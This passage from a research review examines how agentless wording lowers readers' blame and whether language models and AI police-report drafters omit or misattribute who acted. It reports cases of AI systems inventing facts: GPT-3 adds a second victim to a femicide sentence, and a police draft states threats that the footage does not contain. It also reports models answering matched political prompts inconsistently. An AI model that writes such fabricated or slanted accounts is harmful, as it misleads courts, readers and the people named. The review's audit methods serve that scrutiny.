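| Agentless | −6 points* | −0.28* | −0.31* |
| Intransitive | −11 points* | −0.27* | −0.26* |

The passive that names the officer made no significant difference to any of the three measures. It is disputed whether a "by" phrase at the end of a clause plays down the culprit or emphasizes him. In this story it had no measurable effect either way, although the estimate is imprecise enough to allow a drop of seven or eight points in moral responsibility. These figures give little support to style guides that ban passives to protect accountability.

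Both versions without an explicit agent lowered scores on all three measures. The intransitive version had the larger effect on moral responsibility, as the researchers predicted, but both had about the same modest effect on penalties, roughly an eighth of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely answers vary).

Readers who learned that the man was reportedly armed were 9 points less likely to hold the officer morally responsible, the same drop as for leaving out the agent. It is troubling that wording influenced this judgment as much as an important fact about the shooting did. It is somewhat reassuring that the fact mattered more when readers considered punishment, lowering their support for penalties by 0.75 and 0.83 points, nearly three times as much as the wording did.

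The estimated effects of wording were larger when the story didn't mention a weapon. In that case, 80% of the active group held the officer responsible, and the other wordings lowered this by 6, 8 and 15 points. When the man was reportedly armed, the active figure was 66%, and the passive version raised it by 1 point while the others lowered it by 5 and 8. The researchers stress in their abstract that wording matters most when the victim is unarmed, but they acknowledge that the differences between the two sets of effects are not statistically significant. Also, no version described the man as unarmed, and some readers may have assumed that he had a weapon because the police shot him.

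The experiment also can't separate the effect of leaving out the agent from the effect of the phrase "officer-involved shooting", which may matter in its own right, perhaps because it sounds official. The researchers added the phrase to both vaguer versions because they thought that readers of "a man was killed" would have no way to connect the police with the death. Conklin (2022), in *Officer-Involved Shootings*, designed a study of how the phrase influences whether people think the police were justified. Moreno-Medina and colleagues also asked whether the shooting was justified. Among readers who saw no mention of a weapon, average agreement was 2.60 out of 7 in the active group, 0.28 higher in the agentless group and 0.36 higher in the intransitive group. Perceived tone differed more, with 35% of the active group thinking that the story depicted the officer negatively, compared with about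 half that share in each of the vaguer groups.

Opinions about policing in general hardly changed. Participants divided a possible $100 donation between an organization that campaigns for police reform and one that supports officers' safety and health. The active group gave $67 to the reform organization, and the two groups without an explicit agent gave it about $3 less, a difference that could be due to chance.

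The same researchers also looked outside the laboratory, using a national survey of American voters. They matched 23,126 respondents to local television coverage of police killings from the day they answered or the day before. Support for police funding was higher where more of the sentences in that coverage had no explicit agent. Coverage from the following week showed no such link, as one would expect if the news had influenced the answers. The researchers put the increase at 14.8% for every extra ten percentage points of sentences without an explicit agent, which looks like a mistake. If their measure runs from 0 to 1, as the other shares in the article do, the figure in their table implies an increase of about 0.15%. They also did not know whether the respondents had watched the news.

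### What readers could retell

Lower blame might mean that readers of the vaguer versions didn't realize who had fired. To check, Moreno-Medina and colleagues asked participants to retell the story in their own words. Two research assistants coded the retellings of half the sample, 1,198 people, without knowing which version each person had read. The assistants agreed on 85% of the retellings, and the research team settled the rest.

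| Version read | Said that police shot or killed the man | Retold it in the active voice | Gave no agent for the killing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 92% | 73% | 7% |
| Passive | 91% | 59% | 9% |
| Agentless | 90% | 46% | 19% |
| Intransitive | 76% | 38% | 29% |

The agentless row is the best evidence that readers can know who acted and still blame that person less. Readers of the agentless version were only 2 points less likely than the active group to say that police shot or killed the man, a difference well within chance, but they were 6 points less likely to hold the officer morally responsible. The penalty results also support this. Readers of the intransitive version left out the shooter far more often than readers of the agentless one, but the two groups reduced the penalties by about the same amount. If people had blamed less only because they had missed who fired, the intransitive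 version should have reduced penalties much more.

This is a good reason to measure recoverability (whether a reader can work out who was responsible) separately from blame, but it doesn't prove that the two differ here. With only about 300 retellings for each version, the true loss in the agentless group could be as large as 8 points, enough to explain the whole drop in moral responsibility. The coding is also a concern, because some retellings in the agentless group must have received two conflicting labels. Coders labeled 90% as saying explicitly that police shot or killed the man and 19% as giving no agent for the killing. Perhaps they accepted "officer-involved shooting" as an explicit statement that an officer fired, in which case the 90% would be too high.

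An auditor should also ask readers who acted before asking anything that could reveal the answer. One question in this study asked whether the officer "was justified in shooting the person", which reveals who fired. The researchers write that participants retold the story at the end of the survey, so they may have learned who fired from the question rather than the story. The printed questionnaire lists the retelling before the questions on responsibility, which would avoid the problem, but participants may have seen a different order on screen.

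People also reused the wording they had read. The share who retold the story in the active voice fell from 73% to 38% across the four versions, and the share who left out the agent rose from 7% to 29%. People retold the story only minutes after reading it, so these results don't show what they would repeat a week later. Even so, a worker who reads that "212 roles were eliminated" could easily repeat those words to a colleague, who wouldn't learn from them who made the decision.

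The retellings are harder to interpret because readers could copy the story's wording. Someone who knew that the officer had fired could still write "a man died in an officer-involved shooting" because the phrase was fresh in their mind. Some of the 16-point drop in the intransitive group may therefore come from people who knew who fired but didn't say so. Asking "Who shot the man?" would have tested what they knew better than asking for a summary.

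### A restaurant fire and a torn costume

Intransitive verbs had larger effects in earlier experiments on accidents. In *How much for a transitive?*, Fausey and Boroditsky (2010) gave 236 Stanford students a story about Mrs Smith, who starts a fire as she gets up to leave a restaurant. In one version, she "toppled the candle" and "ignited the whole tablecloth". In the other, "the candle toppled" and "the whole tablecloth ignited". The versions differed only in six clauses changed in this way.

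Students who read the first version rated Mrs Smith's blame at 4.83 out of 7, compared with 4.01 for the second. They also thought she should pay $935 of the $1,500 damage, compared with $689. Both effects are about half a standard deviation, some four times the effect on penalties in the police experiment. They may be larger because Fausey and Boroditsky changed more of the text and because an accident leaves more room for doubt about whether anyone was at fault, but the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

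Both versions of the fire story make it fairly clear whose napkin it was, so they more likely differ in what they imply about causation. "She toppled the candle" makes Mrs Smith the cause, whereas a candle can topple because the table is unsteady. The researchers asked readers about blame and money but not about causation, so the experiment can't show how much of the shift in blame came from readers who thought she had done less.

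A second study, with 179 students, tested whether wording affects punishment when readers have already been given a verdict on blame. Each student learned that an independent panel had rated Mrs Smith's blame at 1, 4 or 7 on a scale from 0 to 8. Students charged her more when the panel's rating was higher, but across the three ratings combined, those who read the agentive version still charged her $153 more, or 26%. Fausey and Boroditsky conclude that wording can influence a penalty independently of guilt. They may be right, but the students could have disagreed with the panel and fined her according to their own view of her blame.

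The third study concerned the 2004 Super Bowl, where Justin Timberlake pulled at Janet Jackson's costume and exposed her breast on live television. Of 589 people recruited online, some only read an account of the event, some read it and then watched six seconds of video, and some watched the video before reading. Participants read either that Timberlake "unfastened a snap and tore part of the bodice" or that "a snap unfastened and part of the bodice tore".

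Participants divided the blame among Timberlake, Jackson and chance. Timberlake received 38.8% after the agentive account and 30.5% after the non-agentive one, while chance received 33.9% and 42.9%. Jackson's share did not change significantly, so most of the blame taken off Timberlake went to chance. The average fine proposed for him also fell, from about $89,000 to $58,000. The effect of wording did not differ significantly between people who saw the video and people who didn't.

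The design is a good model for an audit because it shows where readers place the blame. A single rating for Keller could show that the Norvale notice lowers her blame, but not whether readers have shifted it to the board, the workers or "difficult trading conditions". Readers who shift it to the board may complain about the wrong people, and those who shift it to trading conditions may not complain at all.

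Tonković, Vlašiček and Dumančić (2022) repeated the restaurant studies in *Preregistered direct replication of the linguistic frame effect on perceived blame*. They used the original materials with a large sample of native English speakers in the United States and again found effects on both blame and the proposed payment. Among Croatian students reading in Croatian, agentive wording increased blame less than it did in English, and it did not affect the proposed payment in either study. The two groups differed in country and background as well as language, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of Croatian grammar. It does suggest that a company with offices in several countries should test its notices in each language.

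Sudo, Durant and colleagues (2019) also found, in the conference poster *'he Ignited the Napkin' Versus 'the Napkin Ignited'*, that the wording of an accident description changed how American undergraduates assigned blame and costs. The protagonist's race affected their judgments too, but the researchers found no significant interaction between race and wording.

### When the judgment comes before the wording

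Records of real trials seem to offer stronger evidence than stories about napkins. Fausey and Boroditsky searched transcripts of 197,745 trials held between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Where the record contained "broke it", 76% of cases ended in a guilty verdict, compared with 70% for "it broke". The figures were 77% for "burned it" and 57% for "it burned", and 65% for "killed" and 56% for "died".

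These differences could arise even if the wording did not influence the jury, since witnesses are more likely to testify that a man burned a barn if he did burn it. Fausey and Boroditsky make this point and ran experiments because of it.

There is some direct evidence that people's judgments affect their choice of verb. In *Does Linguistic Behavior Influence Blame and Punishment?*, participants watched an event in which someone caused damage on purpose, caused it by accident or was only a bystander. They then described the event and decided how much the person should pay. Those who thought the damage was intentional were more likely to use agentive verbs, and those who used agentive verbs tended to demand more money. A belief that the person acted on purpose could have led participants both to choose those verbs and to demand more money, so the second finding doesn't establish that language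 affects punishment.

In *Assessing Cognitive Linguistic Influences in the Assignment of Blame*, Zhou, Smith and Lee (2021) analysed more than 22,000 posts on a forum where people describe a conflict and other users vote on whether the writer was in the wrong. Writers who received different verdicts also differed in how often they used the passive about themselves and how often they appeared as agent or patient. Unlike the experiments, this study used real disputes and real verdicts. But people who behaved badly had different events to describe, and perhaps a stronger motive to describe them vaguely, so here too the votes may reflect the behaviour rather than the grammar.

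An audit that starts from a source record can avoid this problem, because both drafts describe the same events and each reader is randomly assigned one of them.

### Reports of violence against women

*Responsibility Perspective Transfer for Italian Femicide News* (Minnema, Lai and colleagues, 2023) introduces the task of rewriting femicide reports by machine so that readers hold the perpetrator more responsible. It illustrates the task with "Husband kills wife" and "Her love for him became fatal", which could describe the same killing. The paper uses ratings from an earlier study, in which 240 people judged 400 sentences from human-written Italian news. The ratings are valuable here because they cover separately whether a sentence blames the murderer, whether it presents the event as caused by a human, and whether it focuses on the murderer.

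The researchers took pairs of sentences about the same case, one with below-average blame and one with above-average blame, and scored them using software from the same earlier study that predicts such ratings. The sentences differed by about 0.96 standard deviations in blame, 0.59 in human causation and 1.12 in focus. The researchers had chosen the pairs for their difference in blame, so it would be natural for the other gaps to be smaller, which makes the larger gap in focus more interesting. In this sample, sentences that blamed the murderer more differed from the others chiefly in how much they were about him, and less in whether they made clear that a person had caused the death.

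The scores come from software that predicts human ratings but accounts for only about 60% to 65% of the variation in them. The paired headlines also differ in more than wording. In one pair, the milder headline reports that a woman has been found dead at home and that her partner is under suspicion. The stronger one reports that someone massacred her and that police have arrested her partner for voluntary homicide. A reader who blames the partner more after learning of the arrest is responding to new information rather than style. A journalist writing before the arrest would also have had good reason to be cautious.

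Readers can also blame the victim. Minnema and colleagues cite earlier research, including Henley, Miller and Beazley's *Syntax, semantics, and sexual violence* (1995), as evidence that language which keeps perpetrators in the background encourages readers to blame victims. They also cite a 2018 Italian survey of young people in which 57% of boys and 39% of girls thought that a woman is at least partly responsible for the violence she has suffered. Readers with such views may blame the victim with little prompting from a headline. In the Norvale case, a notice could similarly lead readers to blame the depot's workers for its closure, so a reader test should include the workers among the parties readers can blame.

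### Whether less blame is a mistake

A company could accept all of these findings and still defend its notice. The source record doesn't show how much blame a person deserves, so wording that reduces blame may make readers' judgments fairer. Keller may have closed the depot to save the rest of the company, and an account that begins with her name might make readers angrier than the facts justify.

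In the police experiment, vaguer wording may have improved participants' estimates of how many people the police kill in the United States each year. The active group guessed 1,353 on average, and the groups without an explicit agent guessed about 134 fewer, which was closer to the actual number. Moreno-Medina and colleagues put that number at over 1,000, and Mapping Police Violence, the database they used for police killings, lists 7,663 in seven years, or about 1,100 a year.

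Readers can also reasonably treat wording as evidence. If writers tend to use agentive verbs for deliberate acts, someone who reads "the napkin ignited" can sensibly infer that the writer thought the fire was an accident. "A man died in an officer-involved shooting" does not establish who fired, so a reader who declines to hold the officer responsible from that sentence alone is being careful.

Keller did the same thing whichever draft people read. Random assignment should give the two groups similar values on average, so if one group blames her much more than the other, they can't both be right about how much she deserves. The difference doesn't show which group is closer, but it does show that their judgment of her depends on the wording the company approved, not just on her conduct.

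This reply is strongest when both versions give readers the same facts, but the experiments seldom do this. In the police study, only the active and passive versions gave the same facts, apart from a stray plural in "shot by police officers", and they produced no significant difference. The two versions that lowered blame also withheld or blurred the shooter's identity. The Timberlake study comes closer, because the video showed everyone the same movement. But six seconds of film can't show whether he meant to tear the costume, and "he unfastened a snap" suggests intention more strongly than "a snap unfastened". The experiments therefore provide good evidence that accounts reduce blame when they omit or weaken the agent, but much less evidence that grammar reduces blame when the information stays the same.

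The company left out of the Norvale notice the fact that workers needed to assign blame, so a worker who reads it and blames nobody in particular has not reasoned badly. An auditor can measure the effect of this omission by adding a third group that reads the source record instead of either draft. If readers of the draft name Keller as often as readers of the record do but blame her less, the wording deserves scrutiny. If they can't name her, the omission is the first problem to address, and it would be a fault even if blame for her stayed the same.

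Such a test takes many more people than an annotator test. An auditor needs about 420 readers for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 72% to 63% in the share who hold someone responsible, at the 5% significance level. Detecting a fall from 72% to 66%, the difference between the active and agentless versions in the police study, takes about 930 readers for each version. That study had about 600 for each wording, which is one reason to treat its separate estimates with more caution than the pooled one.

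Readers who notice that an agent is missing may also try to find out who it was. Hemsley and Pavão (2025) registered an experiment to test this in *Obfuscatory language, information acquisition, and opinions*. They planned to show 2,500 people an active or intransitive report of a fatal traffic stop, then offer a button marked "See facts" before asking about moral responsibility and legal penalties. For a random half of participants, the button would include a note that the facts take 10 to 15 seconds to read. If more people click because of the note, the researchers can estimate how much seeing the facts changes opinions, but such a small change to the label may persuade very few.

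Unlike the older experiments, the plan treats the clarity of the agent, the search for information and blame as separate outcomes. However, the facts behind the button use the same wording as the report, so a reader who clicks after the intransitive version gets more intransitive text. In one secondary question, participants rate how clear it was who caused the death, but none of the listed outcome questions has them identify who it was. Someone who confidently chose the wrong person would therefore give the same answer as someone who chose the right one.

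## Controlled studies of what language models write

People wrote the stories in those experiments. To learn whether a language model would use the same wording, researchers must control its input and measure what it writes. Several groups have done this for grammar by counting nominalizations, passives and similar forms. Far fewer have checked whether the text still mentions who was responsible.

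### More nouns, and sometimes fewer passives

Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, took human-written English texts from six genres, including news, fiction and academic writing, and cut two consecutive pieces of about 500 words from each. They gave the first piece to six language models with instructions to write 500 more words in the same style, and compared each continuation with the second piece. They dropped texts for which any model had refused or given unusable output, which left 8,290 texts.

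The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o Mini, along with two sizes of Meta's Llama 3, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. A base model has only learned to continue text. An instruction-tuned model has been trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks, and is the kind a company would normally use to draft a notice. Comparing the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama gives a good idea of how the extra training affects a model's style.

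Instruction tuning makes a model's prose heavier in nouns. The instruction-tuned models used nominalizations 1.5 to 2 times as often as people did, and GPT-4o used them 2.1 times as often. The instruction-tuned models also used present participial clauses, such as "resulting in job losses", 2 to 5 times as often as people did. The base versions of Llama were closer to the human rates for both.

The pattern is less uniform for passives. In this table, the human rates are per 1,000 tokens (roughly words), and the other columns give each pair of models' rates as percentages of the human rate.

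| Form | Human rate | GPT-4o models | Llama, tuned | Llama, base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless passive ("roles were eliminated") | 7.8 | 51–53% | 89–96% | 98–101% |
| Passive with "by" | 0.9 | 56–63% | 107–118% | 103–113% |
| Past participle after a noun ("roles eliminated in May") | 1.5 | 235–257% | 75% | 129–131% |

Only the GPT-4o models used agentless passives half as often as people did, while the tuned Llama models used them nearly as often as people. A company that counted only agentless passives would conclude that GPT-4o hides the agent half as often as a human writer and that Llama hides it about as often. It would miss the rise in nominalizations in all four tuned models.

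The drop in GPT-4o's passives is also less reassuring than it looks. About nine in ten passives had no "by" phrase in the human text, and the same was true of the GPT-4o models' text. They wrote fewer passives, but the ones they wrote were no more likely to name who acted. They also made much more use of phrases like "roles eliminated in May", which is a passive without its "was" or "were". The increase in these phrases offsets more than half of the fall in agentless passives. (Some of them do name an agent, as in "roles eliminated by the department", and the count doesn't separate those.)

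None of these rates measures missing agents directly. The count of nominalizations includes words like "robustness", which describe a quality and have no agent to omit. Participial clauses usually take their subject from the main clause, so the agent is clear when GPT-4o writes that a wrestler "dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows". The agent is missing when the main clause names nobody, as in "A strategic review concluded in March, resulting in the closure of the depot". One sentence from Llama describes schemes that reduce "deforestation, habitat destruction, and pollution" without mentioning anyone who fells trees or pollutes. That may be a reasonable way to write about schemes, but there is no source record to check it against because the models made up their continuations.

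### Newer models

The preference for nouns also appears in models newer than GPT-4o and Llama 3, which date from 2024. In *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026) tested seven instruction-tuned open models, including Qwen 3 and Gemma 3, on five kinds of writing, one of them BBC news. Their prompts described the situation and the topic rather than giving the models the opening of a human text to continue. This is closer to how a manager would ask for a notice. The models still used nominalizations and present participial clauses more often than humans did in almost every combination of model and kind of writing. Larger models were not reliably more human-like than smaller ones.

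How much a model's prose differs from human prose depends on the model. Reinhart's annotated list of research on LLM writing, *llm style*, describes a 2025 benchmark by Milička, Marklová and Cvrček that applied the continuation method to many more systems, including versions of Gemini and Claude. The models tended to write denser, more informational prose than people, but by widely varying amounts. An auditor should therefore test the model that a company actually uses, and test again after an upgrade.

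Evidence on the leading models of 2026 concerns sentences in which a thing is the subject of a verb that normally needs a living subject, as in "this asymmetry bites", rather than passives or nominalizations. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) counted such sentences in chats, coding sessions and essays from models including Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. All nine of the frontier and near-frontier models wrote them more often than people did in comparable genres.

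The researchers also used software to translate the models' sentences into Japanese and back, which keeps most of the meaning but changes the wording. These subjects became less common in almost all of the frontier and near-frontier models' text. Translation software tends to favor ordinary phrasing, so this suggests that the models hadn't used a plainer wording that was available.

This is only loosely relevant to the Norvale notice. "The review decided to close the depot" would count, since reviews don't decide things. "A strategic review led to the closure" probably would not, because a review can lead to a closure, yet it leaves Keller out just as completely. Many of the sentences that do count are harmless figures of speech about computer code.

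Clark and colleagues suspect that training for mathematics, coding and reasoning favors compressed language. To test this, they trained a language model under a penalty for length. It learned to pick the shorter of two ways to express the same meaning, even in constructions absent from that training. They did not test whether the penalty makes the model leave out who acted. This should be tested, because companies often ask for short notices, and adding "by the human resources department" to "212 workers were dismissed" more than doubles its length.

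A model may also edit a notice that a person has written. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that models cut pronouns by 31% to 56% even when told to make minimal edits, whereas people who revised text typically changed the share of any part of speech by less than 5%. The researchers link the loss to a shift away from first-person writing. A model might change a nurse's "I gave the wrong drug" to "the wrong drug was administered". The percentages don't show how often edits remove the person responsible, since some of the missing pronouns will not have referred to whoever acted, and the model may have replaced others with names.

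Polishing can remove other kinds of attribution. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) reports that models often delete references when asked to improve a scientific text. The claims stay in the text, but readers can no longer tell who made them.

### Harms with a known perpetrator

The most useful experiment would give a model a record of who harmed whom, have it write an account, and measure how often readers or software could identify the responsible party from that account. It would then repeat this with a different responsible party, such as a civilian in place of a police officer, to see whether the model's accounts obscure responsibility more for some people than for others. No published study of this kind is easy to find for police shootings, war or gendered violence. A study of corporate wrongdoing is harder to rule out, because it could be in the business, law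 or accounting literature.

Researchers have studied closely related questions. Liu and colleagues reviewed nine papers on erasure by language systems and found definitions concerning gender identities, cultures and ways of knowing, among other things. They recommend more work on tasks where the source determines what the output should contain, such as translation. *The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (2026) describes research on language models and intimate violence as sparse. It examines whether a chatbot will write a perpetrator's self-justification on request, not whether it will leave him out of a report.

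News summaries have received more attention. *Frame In, Frame Out* (2025) examines 27 summarization models, several of which framed the news more often than human-written summaries did. Framing here means adding an interpretive angle to the events. A summary of a shooting can name or omit the shooter whether or not it adds such an angle, so the framing rate doesn't measure agent recall.

*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that a model's treatment of responsibility may depend on who is responsible. The researchers gave models matched requests about subjects on opposite sides of American political debate. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then judged whether each model's two answers differed in their use of 38 techniques for favoring a side, including agentless passives and nominalization. On a scale where 100% means no detected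 difference, GPT-5.5 scored 38.0%, and the highest-scoring commercial model, Grok 4.1 Fast, scored 47.4%. Although GPT-5.5 judged its own answers, the researchers report that other judges ranked the models in the same order.

In one example, the researchers asked GPT-5.5 to criticize Christianity and then Islam. It attributed harms to Christianity itself and to Christian authorities and institutions. For Islam, it declined to attack the religion as a whole and attributed harms to extremist movements, theocratic governance and patriarchal interpretations. The judge considers the answer on Islam protective, and Phan and colleagues regard the difference as bias. The two answers are clearly inconsistent, but somebody trying to find out who was responsible would probably learn more from the one on Islam, because "extremist movements" is more precise than the name of a religion with a billion or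 more followers.

Without a source record, readers can't tell which of the two answers assigns responsibility correctly, or whether each should have been more like the other. The published scores also combine all 38 techniques, so they don't show how much of the inconsistency came from missing agents. The study does provide a good reason to vary the responsible party in a future test, since a model might name a warehouse worker more readily than a chief operating officer.

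### Rewriting Italian reports of femicide

In 2023, Minnema and colleagues, whose ratings of Italian sentences appear among the reader experiments, also tried to make models put the perpetrator back. They had models rewrite such sentences so that readers would hold the killer more responsible. Those models are long obsolete, but the way they failed is still instructive.

The sentences came from 2,734 news articles about femicides and other gender-based violence in Italy between 2012 and 2017. The researchers built a test set from the low-blame and high-blame pairs described earlier, after checking by hand that both sentences in each pair described much the same events. This gave 2,571 pairs, or only 304 if no sentence is used more than once.

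The researchers tested two models, mBART and GPT-3. They trained two copies of mBART, a multilingual model, one to raise blame and the other to lower it, with each learning from the other's output. In some versions, they supplied facts about the case as well as the sentence: the names of the victim and killer, their relationship, the weapon and the place. They gave GPT-3 only the sentence and a prompt. The simplest prompt was an instruction to rewrite the sentence and concentrate on the culprit. Other prompts included example pairs, either drawn at random from the news or chosen by hand from GPT-3's earlier rewrites.

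The same prediction software scored the blame in each result, in standard deviations from the average sentence. Volunteers rated blame and similarity to the original out of 10.

| Text | Predicted blame | Blame, human rating | Similarity, human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original sentences | −0.51 | | |
| mBART, sentence only | −0.25 | 2.1 | 7.7 |
| mBART, sentence then case facts | −0.19 | 2.5 | 6.8 |
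| mBART, case facts then sentence | +0.28 | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| GPT-3, instruction only | −0.16 | 2.8 | 6.5 |
| GPT-3, random examples | −0.38 | 2.1 | 8.2 |
| GPT-3, chosen examples, first set | +0.11 | 3.6 | 8.0 |
| GPT-3, chosen examples, second set | −0.12 | 3.8 | 6.6 |
| High-blame news sentences | +0.45 | | |

Every method raised predicted blame, but none raised it to the level of journalists' sentences. mBART came closest when it received the case facts first, but that version also strayed furthest from the original. Minnema and colleagues preferred GPT-3 with the first set of chosen examples, which did reasonably well on both counts. The human ratings come from only four people the researchers knew, and they call that part of the study a pilot.

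The examples are more informative than the scores. In one case, a man had stabbed his former partner and then killed himself, and the original sentence quoted somebody asking how people are supposed to feel "when there have been two deaths". GPT-3 kept the question but added that a man had killed first his ex-wife and then his new partner, which increased the blame by inventing a second victim. In another case, the original reported that the dead woman's partner was under suspicion, and GPT-3 called him the principal suspect.

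Given the case facts, mBART turned the question about two deaths into a correct statement of who had killed whom and how. It dropped the question, which partly explains its low score for similarity to the original. But similarity is an awkward standard when the original leaves out the killer, because adding his name also lowers the score. An auditor who compared the rewrites with a source record would credit mBART for naming the killer, mark the dropped question as an omission, and catch the victim GPT-3 invented.

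A company that tells a model to "make this notice more accountable" without giving it the record is repeating the GPT-3 half of this experiment. Current models follow instructions far better, but nothing in "212 roles were eliminated" identifies who eliminated them.

### Tone and style rules

Companies rarely ask explicitly for less accountability and are more likely to ask for a professional or empathetic tone. No published experiment seems to measure how either request affects whether a model names the people responsible. A professional tone might add nominalizations, because they are common in formal prose. An empathetic tone could produce "the difficult decision was made", which expresses sympathy but omits the decision-maker, or "I made this decision, and I am sorry", which makes clear who decided. Testing the effect would require giving a model the same record with and without the request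 and comparing agent recall.

The evidence on explicit rules is better. *Breaking the Illusion of Identity in LLM Tooling* (Miller, 2026) tests seven rules meant to stop AI coding tools from sounding like colleagues. One rule bans the first person, so "Let me read the file" becomes "Reading the file", and "I verified that the test passes" becomes "The test passes". Miller ran 30 programming tasks through Claude Sonnet 4, 13 times with the rules and 13 times without. With the rules, first-person markers fell from 735 to 1 and the answers were 49% shorter, but Miller did not check whether the answers were also worse.

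Miller's reason for the rules is sensible. Readers may trust "I've fixed the bug" because it sounds as though someone has checked, whereas "Applied patch to line 42" prompts them to check for themselves. Since software can't be a responsible party, deleting its "I" does not by itself lower agent recall. But "The test passes" omits the claim that anyone ran the test. If several programmers and AI tools share a project, log entries like "Applied patch to line 42" won't show which of them did what unless the system records it separately.

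The larger danger is that someone reuses the rules, which forbid "we" and "our" as well as "I", for a different kind of document. In a company notice, "we dismissed 212 workers" at least identifies the organization. A model that has to avoid "we" could easily write "212 workers dismissed", which doesn't identify it, but could also write "Norvale dismissed 212 workers", which does. Miller tested only programming tasks, so there is no evidence on which a model would choose.

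### Defaults and obedience

A model may leave someone out by default or because it was instructed to. If Norvale asks for a notice without saying whom to mention, and the model leaves out Keller, the omission is the model's default behavior. If the company's prompt includes "do not name executives", the model is following instructions, and the omission is the company's decision. Readers are equally uninformed in both cases, but changing the model would fix only the first.

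The studies above measure different things. Reinhart and colleagues asked models to match the style of the human text, so the extra nominalizations were a habit that persisted despite the instructions. Miller measured how well models followed rules, and the software detected no violations in 93% of the conversations under those rules. Minnema and colleagues asked for text that assigned more blame, and the output assigned somewhat more but also contained a few invented details.

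Vague requests seem to do little to change a model's habits of style. *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human* (2025) describes the same noun-heavy prose and reports that prompting reduced some of the differences only marginally. Miller's rules probably worked so well because they were concrete, with a list of forbidden words and an example for each rule. "State who took each action, using the names and offices in the record" is also concrete, and might work better than "be transparent". Further training is another option. In a 2025 study on Reinhart's list, training models on real tweets greatly reduced the differences between their tweets and human ones.

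An auditor can test whether a model omits names by default or because of its instructions by running the same record through it with a bare request for a notice, then with the company's usual instructions, and then with an explicit instruction to name whoever took each action. If Keller appears only in the last version, the model can name her but doesn't do so unprompted. If she appears in the bare version but not under the company's instructions, those instructions are the cause. The auditor needs every instruction the model received, including any in a configuration file like Miller's, which the employee who typed "write a notice about Dunmore" may never have seen.

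## Accounts drafted with AI in real institutions

In a laboratory, a researcher can keep a model's instructions, input and first draft, but an outside auditor of an institution's documents often gets only the final text, after an employee has edited it. Police reports are the best illustration of the difference this makes, because criminologists have run trials of the drafting tools that police departments use, and body-worn cameras often provide a recording to check a report against. A model drafts these reports and an officer edits them, so a mistake can come from either.

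A police report is often the only official account of an incident. In *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports*, Ferguson (2025) explains that these reports influence charges, pretrial detention and plea bargains. If a report names the wrong attacker, that person may go to jail.

When an officer uses force, the person who signs the report is also the person responsible for the act. Police1's *AI can write the police report. But who defends it in court?* describes a federal case over immigration enforcement in Chicago, in which evidence emerged that at least one agent had used ChatGPT to prepare a use-of-force report. The judge questioned the agents' credibility and found discrepancies between official accounts and video. These findings don't show that ChatGPT caused the discrepancies, since officers can write misleading reports without it.

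### From body-camera audio to a signed report

Draft One is the most popular AI tool for drafting police reports in the United States. Its maker, Axon, is also the largest supplier of body-worn cameras to American police, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that wants police to stop using AI to write reports.

Kulkarni, Yang and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for Axon, explain how the company's drafting system works in *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs*. After an officer uploads the footage, automatic speech recognition (ASR) software transcribes the audio, and a language model writes a narrative from the transcript. The officer also enters the type of incident and the seriousness of any charge, but the model does not use these details, so that it won't write conclusions about the suspect into the draft.

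Where the transcript lacks information, the model leaves a placeholder beginning with "INSERT". The officer must edit every placeholder and then sign the draft with their full name. A sample draft in Axon's *Comparing quality between Officer-only and Draft One report narratives* has a placeholder for the officer's "justification for issuing a warning instead of a citation". Leaving this blank is sensible because the officer made that decision and a microphone can't pick up a reason nobody spoke.

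Draft One does not process the video, so it has an incomplete record of who did what. If one man shoves another without speaking, the camera may capture the shove, but the report will include it only if the officer adds it. A placeholder may prompt the officer to do so, though EFF points out that officers can quickly delete them.

The microphone can also pick up voices that have nothing to do with the incident. Sims's *That time when an AI police report hallucinated an officer turning into a frog* describes a draft from Heber City, Utah, that contained this error because *The Princess and the Frog* was playing in the background. The officer caught the mistake, but a threat overheard from a television crime drama would be easier to miss.

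Truleo, a rival product, can draft a report from a different source, a voicemail left by the officer, as Walley and Glasspoole-Bird (2025) describe in *An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence to Witness Statement*. An auditor could compare the report with the voicemail to see whether the software had changed the officer's account, but could not tell from this whether the officer was right about who did what.

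### Errors about who did what

A draft can be clear about who acted and still be wrong. Transcription software has to work out who is speaking, and Kulkarni and colleagues acknowledge that it can attribute some of one person's words to another, especially when people talk at once.

Suppose an officer interviews a couple after a fight, and the man says "I threw the first punch." If the transcript assigns that line to the woman, the draft may read "Ms Hale stated that she threw the first punch." A parser or an annotator would identify her as the one who threw it, and only the recording would show the error.

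Participants in Arizona focus groups on Truleo said some drafts misidentified speakers. Focus groups can establish that a fault occurs but not how often. A second model is not a reliable remedy. A language model used to correct transcripts and speaker labels can add new errors unless it has had further training for the task, according to evidence cited in *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (Calder, Oswald and colleagues, 2026), a study of the risks in England and Wales.

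The prosecutors' office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, refuses police narratives written with AI. Its concerns include drafts that mix up witnesses' names and add officers who weren't at the scene, according to *Yapay zeka ABD polisine bela oldu*, a second-hand Turkish news report from DonanımHaber.

A better documented error comes from Australia, where police tested Draft One on a past case, ABC News reported in October 2026. *AI is writing police reports, but studies find it doesn't save time* (Fradella and White, 2026) recounts that a draft said someone with a hidden firearm had "previously made threats" against a woman's life. According to the officer who reviewed the footage, the woman had said there were "no threats or anything like that".

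This error would not count toward agent recall or the misattribution rate, because the record contains no threat. It belongs in the separate tally of unsupported attributions, which the auditor has to compile by starting from the draft rather than the record.

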